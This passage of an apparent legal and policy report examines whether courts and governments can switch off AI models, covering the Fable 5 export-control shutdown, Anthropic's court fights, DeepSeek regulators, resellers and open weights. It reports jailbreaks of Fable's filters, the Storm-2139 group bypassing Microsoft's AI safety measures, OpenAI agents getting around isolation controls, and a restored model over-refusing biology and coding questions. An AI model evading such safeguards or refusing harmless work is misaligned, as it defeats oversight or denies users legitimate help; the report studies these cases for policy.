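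DeCSS needed almost no upkeep, because the studios could not change CSS without making millions of existing players useless. Downloaded model weights also need little upkeep, and people still run models that their makers have withdrawn.

The case for court orders is strongest when someone sells the file. A seller needs a name that customers trust, a way to take payment and often a place in an app store, and a claimant can target all of these. Nintendo targeted Eden's Android app on Google's store as well as GitHub, and the project survived as software that enthusiasts find and install themselves.

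Legal action can also encourage copying, as the T-shirts and Corley's growing list of links suggest. It is hard to tell how much of that copying would have happened anyway. In July 1999, months before anyone sued, a commenter on the programmers' site Slashdot urged people to download code for unscrambling DVDs and spread it as widely as possible.

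## Can a hosted AI model be switched off?

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, at least on the servers it controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department restricted who could use its two newest models. The department acted without a court. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether a company has also stopped using a model itself, stopped training the next one or deleted the weights. If the developer is abroad, a national authority may be able to do little more than have its app removed from app stores.

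### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had filters that blocked many requests about hacking. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it for defensive security work.

Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Older Claude models kept working. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor's blog, software that called Fable through the API got error messages, while Anthropic's own apps switched to an older model,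 Claude Opus 4.8.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer, because Anthropic restored access there separately.

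Fable was therefore offline for 19 days, five more than a US emergency order made without notice normally lasts.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). But US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The directive covered a Canadian working in Texas but not an American on holiday in Paris, so blocking users by location would not have been enough.

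The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. Wilful breaches of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the company had a strong reason not to guess customers' nationality.

With a grace period of a few weeks, Anthropic might have been able to ask customers for proof of nationality and keep serving those who provided it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. Such controls would make it easier to limit the next shutdown to foreign customers, but those customers would still lose access, and everyone would have to identify themselves to use a chatbot.

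### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The government feared that attackers could get around Fable's filters. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable or withdraw it, and that Amodei had refused.

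Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the flaw was too small to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in statute.

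Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, and that every model tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the exploit code. If so, the shutdown did not reduce this particular danger, because Anthropic's apps had moved Fable's users to Opus 4.8.

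The government could reply that it was worried about what abilities the next bypass might unlock. According to Anthropic, Mythos was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable had the same abilities behind its filters. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported progress towards a much broader bypass. Its researcher Xander Davies said the team had got Fable to give malicious answers within hours, and sometimes to carry out several steps of an attack. These findings are more worrying than the Amazon report, but it is unclear whether they influenced the order.

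### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department relied on its power to control emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and on a regulation about exports that could reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises several doubts about this.

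One issue is what the department controlled. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not specify which item the models were necessary for. An earlier rule on AI exports had covered model weights, but Anthropic's customers never received the weights.

The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. In November the department nevertheless issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's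 *News and Updates*. The rule covers the hardware, not the models that run on it.

The regulation on military intelligence covers specific countries, including China and Russia, whereas the letter required a licence for every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fears about foreign intelligence services. That basis would support a ban on Russian users much better than a ban on Canadian users.

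### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion relied on its contractual right to use Fable and argued that the directive exceeded what export-control laws allow.

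Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", using the language of the four-part test for an injunction. It also described Fable as integral to building and running its platform, but Fable had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown. A judge would probably have asked why Legion couldn't go back to the model it had used the week before. Its better argument was that rivals without foreign developers would gain an advantage that money could not later make up for, though those rivals had lost Fable too.

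The claim that the directive exceeded the department's powers was stronger, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. The Seattle challenge over files for 3D-printed guns failed because of the same exemption. Legion would have had to persuade the court that the department had either violated the Constitution or gone so far beyond the Act that the exemption didn't apply.

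No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped its suit after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic had the most at stake but chose to negotiate. The department can therefore use the same power again, and the legal doubts about it remain. A shutdown of two or three weeks is usually too short for a court to reach a final ruling, and once it ends the customer has little left to sue over.

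### What it took to get the models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the technique described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. When Fable's filters block a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead.

The company also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Ratings would depend on how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on at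 least the first two.

The government wanted things that Anthropic could deliver quickly, and X gave way in Brazil because the demands there were also quick to meet. If the government had demanded a model that nobody could ever trick, Fable might still be offline. The promises of early access and joint research go well beyond repairing one flaw, and a court that closed Fable over the Amazon report could not easily have required them. An agency can ask for far more than a court when it is negotiating with a company whose main product is offline.

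### What the shutdown cost

The older Claude models still worked, so most customers could continue with Opus 4.8 or switch to a competitor. Nobody has published figures on how many switched. Customers had little time to build around Fable in the three days between its launch and withdrawal. Withdrawing a model that businesses had relied on for a year would probably do far more damage.

Some losses were harder to replace. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies doing vital research lost access overnight. The AI Security Institute could no longer test the models, so the order interrupted independent work on the weakness that worried the government. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they had helped to build.

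Anthropic lost sales and some of its reputation for reliability shortly before a planned stock-market listing. It hasn't said how much revenue it lost. Since the restoration, the new classifier has also interfered with more of users' harmless coding work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the restored model refused to answer basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

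OpenAI was the obvious company to gain from the shutdown, but the government had also asked it to limit its next release. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners on 26 June and released it widely only in July, so any gain during the shutdown would have come from its older models. Politicians in France urged Europeans to support Mistral, a French developer, so that Washington could not switch off their software. Over several years, that change in attitude could matter more to American companies than 19 days of lost sales.

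### When courts stopped a ban on Claude

Courts had already dealt with another federal attempt to cut off Anthropic's products. In early 2026 the company was negotiating with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

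On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was naming the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Several agencies stopped using Claude within hours, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

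Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures while the case continued. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) covered the president's directive and Hegseth's, and required the government to report within 11 days on how it was complying. Anthropic had to provide security of $100, compared with $5 million in the Napster case. The order didn't require the military to use Claude, and the department could still move to another supplier by lawful means.

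Lin made her decision final on 27 August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic had shown that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures returned, and the government did not dispute this. Lin refused to delay her order for even seven days, because the government had obeyed the earlier one for five months without identifying any harm.

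The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which registered the case on 2 April, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). The government was also expected to appeal the August ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The injunction gave Anthropic only partial relief, because the department had also labelled it a risk under a different statute. Anthropic had to challenge that label in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the label. According to MeriTalk, it weighed financial harm to one company against judges interfering in military supplies during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems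 and bar contractors from using it on defence work, while the wider ban remains blocked.

The courts differed partly over how much control a developer keeps. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on the department's systems. The government also tests each new version before approving it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to do certain military work. A developer could do that before delivery, without remote access, so Lin's finding doesn't fully address that concern.

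On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to agree, because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Lin's order shows that a judge can stop a government ban within a month. It is less useful as a guide to the Fable directive, because Lin relied heavily on public statements attacking Anthropic's views, while the Fable letter was about a technical weakness. Anthropic would have struggled to prove that the letter was retaliation, particularly after the government lifted the controls in return for technical changes.

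### Checking that a model is no longer public

A court that wanted to stop a hosted model could order the company to do one or more of four things: end public access, stop using the model itself, stop training, or delete the weights. Complying with one order doesn't achieve the others. Anthropic kept Fable's weights throughout the shutdown, so it could restore the model in a day.

Anyone with an account can check whether a public model still responds. A dishonest developer could offer the same model under a new name, but researchers could put the same questions to both and look for matching patterns and mistakes. Light retraining would make the match harder to prove. Outsiders would also struggle to check a model like Mythos, which only selected partners could use, so a court might have to ask those partners.

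The order must also cover every place the model runs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their clouds, so a judge would want to name them in the order or give them notice of it. Anthropic does not control the copies on the Defense Department's systems. Only the department or its contractors could turn those off, so an order against Anthropic alone would leave them running.

### Checking what happens inside the company

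Stopping internal use is a separate matter because a company may use its best model for months before releasing it to customers. The Fable directive restricted some internal use, since it covered foreign employees. Anthropic presumably knows which of its employees are foreign, so it could apply that restriction only to them.

Customers cannot see whether a company's staff are still using a model. A judge would need records of which accounts and programs had loaded it, and someone qualified to read them. Courts have appointed technical advisers before, including in the Napster case. Employees could also report violations, and a company that lied to the judge would risk contempt. But the company produces the records, and an adviser might not notice if a copy were left out.

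OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI built the system for its own safety purposes, but a court could order the company to use it and could observe a test. The company would then find it hard to convince a judge that stopping would take months. However, the 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and the halt leaves the weights in storage, ready to run again. The system would also have to work on a model that was trying to get around it, as OpenAI's agents got around their isolation controls in July.

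Training a large model is easier to detect than internal use. It ties up thousands of chips for weeks, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can see that they are working together on one job. If the developer owns the data centre, the court would need an inspector inside. Smaller training jobs are much easier to hide among a company's other work.

An order to stop training would also need to define carefully what it prohibits. Anthropic repaired Fable by training a new classifier, so a ban on all training would have prevented the repair. Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development of new models partly avoids this problem by allowing development with approved safeguards, but someone would still have to decide when an update counts as a new model.

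OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause shows that a large developer can stop this work for 11 days and survive. However, the pause was voluntary, and OpenAI could decide what to include and when to restart.

### Deleting the weights

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has already made companies delete models. It did so in settlements over misused personal data:

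- Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the models built with those pictures and confirm this in a sworn statement.
- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. In 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. A federal court entered that order.
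- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. In 2023 it agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance, to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

These orders were easier to accept than an order to delete Claude or ChatGPT would be. WW and Rite Aid could run their main businesses without the deleted systems. Everalbum, by then a face recognition company called Paravision, said it had already trained a replacement without the customers' photos. A general-purpose model is its developer's main product, and rebuilding one could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

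Anthropic kept its models under its 2025 copyright settlement with authors, though it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and delete the pirated books it had downloaded. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* called it a win that Anthropic didn't have to "break the models". Because the case settled, a judge never had to decide whether a model trained on the authors' books must be deleted.

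Deletion is also the hardest of the four demands to verify. An inspector can watch a company erase a file but cannot confirm that no copy remains on a backup, a partner's server or an employee's drive. The FTC relied mainly on sworn statements and the threat of penalties. That works reasonably well against an established company, because one employee who knows about a hidden copy can expose it.

A deleted model cannot be restored, even if the company later wins its appeal. Judges should therefore be very reluctant to order deletion before a final ruling. Until then, a court could stop the company from running the model and place a copy with a neutral custodian.

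### DeepSeek's app in Italy and South Korea

All of these checks depend on the court having power over the developer. In early 2025, data-protection authorities in Italy and South Korea tried to act against DeepSeek without a court. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose chatbot had suddenly become one of the world's most downloaded apps.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

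That order was directed at DeepSeek, not at internet providers. According to press reports at the time, the website still opened and people who had already installed the app could still use it. In 2023, OpenAI had chosen to comply with an order from the same authority and taken ChatGPT offline in Italy. DeepSeek's reply gave the authority no reason to expect it to comply, and without a network block the authority could not enforce its order on servers in China.

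South Korea got further with DeepSeek, which acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and removed its app from the country's stores on 15 February. Existing users could still use the app and the website remained open, so the privacy regulator advised people not to enter personal information. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent data, including what people typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek made changes, and the app returned on 28 April.

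The Korean measure put pressure on DeepSeek because the company wanted new customers, but it did little to protect people who already had the app. DeepSeek could resolve the complaint by changing how it handled data, without altering the model.

The authorities could not have withdrawn the model itself, because DeepSeek had published R1's weights on 20 January. Within days, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own clouds, where an Italian business could use it without sending anything to China. For a privacy regulator, that was acceptable, perhaps even good. A court worried about what R1 could help people do would have had to pursue every company that hosted it.

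## Can an order reach resellers of AI models?

An order against the developer of a closed model can stop every lawful reseller at once, because none of them can sell the model once the developer withdraws it. If the model has open weights, such an order stops no resellers, because they have their own copies or buy from someone who does. An order against one reseller stops only that reseller, and its customers can usually buy the same model elsewhere within a day. Suppliers such as web hosts and payment companies can also put pressure on an abusive app, but most such apps have found ways around them.

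### From the developer to the finished app

Several companies can stand between a model's developer and the person who uses it. A cloud marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock, sells access to models from many developers alongside its computing services. An aggregator, such as OpenRouter, offers hundreds of models through one API and one account. It forwards each request to a company that runs the model, pays that company and earns a fee. The maker of an app, such as a coding assistant, comes last, and its users may not know whose model the app uses.

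Anthropic's Fable 5 was on sale at several of these links in June 2026. GitHub (2026) announced on 9 June, the day of the model's release, that customers could use it in Copilot, its coding assistant. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (The State of AI, 2026) reports that Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry marketplace and Copilot all lost the model at once when Anthropic disabled it three days later. The Commerce Department had directed its letter at Anthropic, and Anthropic's compliance was enough to end access through the resellers.

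Suppose the aggregator Quayside sells Marlow, the imaginary chatbot model whose weights only its developer holds, and Tern, an open-weight model from another company. If a court orders Marlow's developer to withdraw it, requests for Marlow from Quayside and every other reseller fail. If a cloud company also ran Marlow on its own machines under licence, the developer would have to tell that company to stop.

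If the court makes the same order against Tern's developer, the developer's website and API close, but Quayside doesn't need either. It runs Tern on rented machines or sends requests to a hosting company that runs it, so the apps that get Tern through Quayside keep working.

An order against Quayside removes both models from its catalogue, but its customers can still buy Marlow from the developer and Tern from another host. Many of these services accept requests in the same format, so a programmer may only have to change an address and a key to switch services. Aggregators can also send a request to a second model automatically when the first is unavailable. Switching can therefore take seconds, and after an order against Marlow, some app users would be talking to Tern without having chosen it.

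### Microsoft's case against sellers of stolen access

Some resellers have no permission to sell. In July 2024 Microsoft found that someone was using a customer's API key, the secret code that identifies a paying account, to make sexualised images of celebrities with an image generator hosted by Microsoft. The company cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

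Microsoft's name for the group behind this is Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote the software and others supplied it to customers, often at several price levels. The customers made thousands of images that Microsoft's rules prohibit.

On 19 December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. It accused them of using stolen credentials to enter its computers, getting around the protections on its software, misusing its trademarks and racketeering. It added claims under Virginia law for interfering with its property and contracts. None of these claims required a judge to decide whether the generated images were unlawful, so the case avoided the free-speech arguments that an order against a chatbot's answers would raise. The computer-intrusion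 claim would be much weaker against a reseller that paid for its own account and broke the terms of use.

The defendants lived in several countries, so Microsoft had to explain why a Virginia court could hear the case. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) points out that the group used one .org and one .net web address, and that the registries for both endings are in Reston, Virginia. The group also stored images on a computer in the state.

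The court issued a temporary restraining order, then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own investigators, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. The court also let Microsoft gather evidence earlier than usual and preserve evidence at companies that hosted other parts of the operation. The seizure was probably as useful to Microsoft for gathering information as for shutting down the operation.

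After the filings became public on 10 January 2025, members of the group began to blame one another. Several suspected members emailed tips to Microsoft's lawyers, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online. On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

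The case does not seem to have produced a judgment. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, mentions only the court order and the seizure. If the defendants never appear, Microsoft can ask for a default judgment. It won a default judgment and a permanent injunction in an earlier case against eight unnamed defendants (Justia, *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8*). A judgment from a Virginia court would still be very hard to enforce in Iran.

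Nobody has published figures on how many customers Storm-2139 lost or where they went. Microsoft's evidence of success is mostly the quarrelling in the group's channels. The group's tools also worked with several other companies' models, so the business could continue even if Microsoft cancelled every stolen key to its own service. Members had also put some of the software in public code repositories, and seizing a domain does not remove those copies.

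### Resellers that come back

Microsoft's action against another group gives a better idea of how long the effects of such a seizure last. Storm-1152, based in Vietnam, sold fake Microsoft accounts and tools for defeating the tests websites use to keep out bots. Microsoft says fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it seized the group's sites. But the group was soon selling again. Microsoft seized another of its domains about six months after the first order, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft seizes domain used by Vietnamese group to sell fake accounts, services*. Microsoft's law firm, Cahill, obtained a supplementary injunction because the defendants had violated the original one (Cahill, 2024).

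In some of Microsoft's cases against state-backed hackers, a court monitor has overseen the dispute after the first order, which lets Microsoft act quickly against new addresses. One case that began in December 2021 had a monitor until June 2025. The same arrangement would suit a case against a reseller of AI access, which might also return quickly after a shutdown. The attack-for-hire sites that came back after the December 2022 seizures typically did so in less than a day.

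Microsoft brought a similar case in May 2026 against people who had resold a service they obtained by fraud. According to internetcases, two of the defendants allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to get certificates that make software look trustworthy, then sold the certificates to criminals who used them to disguise malware. The service was unrelated to AI models, but the same claims would fit someone who opened false accounts to resell access to one.

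In February 2026, Anthropic said that commercial services were reselling access to Claude in China, where it doesn't offer the model, and that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's own API and cloud marketplaces, and new ones replaced those it closed. Anthropic responded by improving detection and tightening account checks rather than by suing. A court order adds little for a developer that can close accounts itself, unless the order reaches the people or websites behind them.

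### The companies behind nudify sites

Besides a model, a finished app usually relies on a web host, a sign-in service and a payment company, any of which can stop serving it. Investigators have traced the suppliers of nudify sites in detail.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) examined 181 nudify sites, which together drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Cloudflare delivered and protected 104 of them, and 28 relied on Vercel, a web-hosting company. Namecheap, which had disabled two addresses of the Grooveshark copycat, had registered 65 of the domain names. The institute, which studies online extremism and abuse, found nothing to suggest that these companies knew how their customers were using the services.

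There are also fewer owners than sites. A closer look at 28 busy sites found at least 12 clusters in which the sites seemed to share an operator. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) had earlier found the same few companies named on several well-known nudify sites. An operator with several sites can send customers to another when one goes down, so a supplier may achieve very little by closing a single account.

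Losing a sign-in button seems to matter least, because a site can ask for an email address instead. In 2024 *WIRED* found Google's sign-in on 16 of the largest nudify sites, Discord's on 13 and Apple's on six. Apple ended the developers' accounts after the magazine contacted it, according to 9to5Mac (2024). *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos and Mantzarlis, 2025) still found Google's sign-in on 53 of 85 sites, and Amazon or Cloudflare services on 62. Ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). Because so many suppliers still served the sites, these figures can't show what would happen if most or all of them withdrew.

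Payment companies have more power, but the operators have prepared to be cut off. Some sites in the institute's sample offered card payments that were actually purchases of cryptocurrency through an intermediary. Others accepted Telegram's in-app currency, which people buy through Apple's or Google's store. One busy site recruited people to collect money through their personal payment accounts, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

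Payment pressure worked better on model-sharing sites with a lawful business to protect. Civitai, where people share image models, lost its card processor in May 2025 and stopped taking cards for new memberships and for the credits users spend on images (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a similar site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic models and models of real celebrities because of pressure from payment companies. No court was involved, and the restriction on pornography also covered images of invented people, which a judge would have had to consider separately before banning.

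App stores can remove apps quickly once they decide to, but nudify websites don't need the stores. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store, and Apple removed 28 after hearing from it, according to ForkLog's *Apple and Google Remove AI ‘Undressing’ Apps from Stores*. The institute could still find such apps easily in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up.

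The clearest success was MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfake videos, which closed in May 2025. Its notice said that "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that lost data made it impossible to continue, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). This is the operator's own account, and it doesn't name the provider. The site was unusually vulnerable because its value lay in its archive of videos and a forum where people bought and sold them. The operator of a nudify site could copy almost everything on it to another host in an afternoon. Congress had also passed a law against publishing such images the week before MrDeepFakes closed, which gave its operator another reason to stop.

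### When the supplier is the better target

Nudify tools typically run on open image models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, so no developer can withdraw the model from them. Grok is a closed model, so the restrictions xAI added in January 2026 affected every user at once. The institute's review suggested that Grok then stopped producing nudified images, although users posted more than 15,000 requests for them in March. The Dutch case showed that the restrictions were incomplete.

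When a reseller sells access to a closed model, it is usually best to order the developer to close only that reseller's account. The order to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked took the same approach. Shutting down the whole model would also cut off every lawful app built on it, which is hard to justify unless the model itself is the danger.

The developer has to be able to recognise the reseller, though. That is easy if the reseller pays under its own name, but if it uses stolen keys or thousands of false accounts, the developer has to keep looking for new ones, and a judge will find it difficult to say how hard the developer must look. Limiting the order to violations the company knows about, as in the Grooveshark case, would leave the developer to decide how much more searching to do. Anthropic kept Fable requests and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, even when customers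 used the model through Copilot, which suggests that developers can see a good deal when they want to.

For resellers of open models, it makes most sense to pursue suppliers that few others could replace. An image model can run on a single good computer, so a nudify site can move easily. Fewer hosts can run the largest open language models, so a reseller that lost its host might have trouble finding another, though nobody seems to have tested this in court. Losing web delivery, domain names and payments at the same time would also be harder to get around than losing one supplier. The institute thinks lasting results would require this kind of coordination. In an interview with Mantzarlis (2026), *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, city attorney David Chiu similarly urged companies serving the trade to do more.

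A claimant should seek an order against the reseller itself if it is an established company and its own conduct is the problem, for instance because it removes safeguards or sells to anyone without checks. If Marlow's developer closed Quayside's account, Quayside could do the same with another model, Tern. A court order against Quayside could cover every model it sells.

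## What could an order against open weights reach?

An order against open weights could shut down the developer's service, remove the model from the main hubs and stop established companies from running it for customers. It couldn't delete the copies on private machines. How much those copies matter depends largely on the model's size, because a small model runs on a laptop, while the largest ones need servers that few people own.

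### Five places where copies sit

Suppose a court orders the withdrawal of Tern, the imaginary open-weight model that Quayside resells. Tern's developer could close its own service, delete the download page and stop releasing new versions in an afternoon, but that wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update to the hosted model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. That figure includes repeated downloads of the same file by programs, so the number of separate copies is smaller, though nobody knows how much smaller.

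The licence may give the developer some power over those copies. Meta's Llama licence requires anyone who breaks its terms to delete the model, and a court could enforce that against a particular violator. But developers publish many models under the Apache or MIT licences, which let anyone copy the files and pass them on. The Apache licence is expressly irrevocable, so a developer ordered to withdraw a model released under it would have no ground for telling others to stop sharing it.

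A US judge could next order Hugging Face, an American model hub, to delete Tern's page. ModelScope, a hub owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, would probably ignore the same order. A hub can find exact copies automatically, because identical files produce the same digital fingerprint, but it can't find derivatives that way, since retraining or compressing a model changes the file. Uploaders can state which model theirs is based on, and Hugging Face uses these statements to list a model's derivatives, but someone evading an order would leave the field blank. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights and for hiding identifying marks in them, but a person who makes some effort can defeat both kinds of method.

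A judge would also have to decide whether an order against a model covers its derivatives, and there can be a great many of them. Developers put more than 500 derivatives of DeepSeek's R1 on Hugging Face within about a week of its release in January 2025, and Alibaba counted more than 180,000 derivatives of its Qwen models by early 2026. Most derivatives are harmless adaptations, for instance to a language that the original handles badly.

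Companies that run Tern for paying customers are easy to find because they advertise. In October 2026 the three most used models on the aggregator OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne. But an injunction against the developer wouldn't normally bind a host that has its own copy of the weights, so the claimant would need a separate claim against each host or a statute that covered all of them.

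A business that runs a model in-house is harder to spot. Thomson Reuters, the information company, retrained Qwen and runs it entirely on its own systems. DoorDash, a delivery company, sends some internal tasks to Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anysphere based the model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a version of Kimi. Companies like these would almost certainly obey an order, but a claimant would first have to learn that they use the model, which their customers often don't know.

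To reach copies of the weights on private machines, a claimant would have to identify and sue each person separately, or the police would need a warrant for each search. Police carry out such searches for child sexual abuse images because possessing them is a crime, but possessing an ordinary language model isn't a crime in the United States.

### Four tools that came back

No court seems to have ordered anyone to withdraw an open-weight model. The closest evidence comes from three tools that their makers withdrew voluntarily and one family of models that leaked.

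DeepNude was a desktop program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its anonymous creator withdrew it on 27 June 2019, four days after offering it for download and one day after the press reported on it. He predicted that copies would circulate anyway. Within a week people were sharing them on Telegram, 4chan and GitHub, and some were selling them. In July GitHub deleted the copies it found. In October 2020 the security company Sensity reported on a Telegram bot that seemed to use DeepNude's code. The bot's users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

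Meta announced its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved researchers. On 3 March someone posted a link on 4chan to a torrent of all four sizes, and by the next day there were copies on Hugging Face. Meta complained on 6 March, and Hugging Face removed them. GitHub later removed a script that downloaded the weights from another source. But versions that users had converted to a different format stayed on Hugging Face for months.

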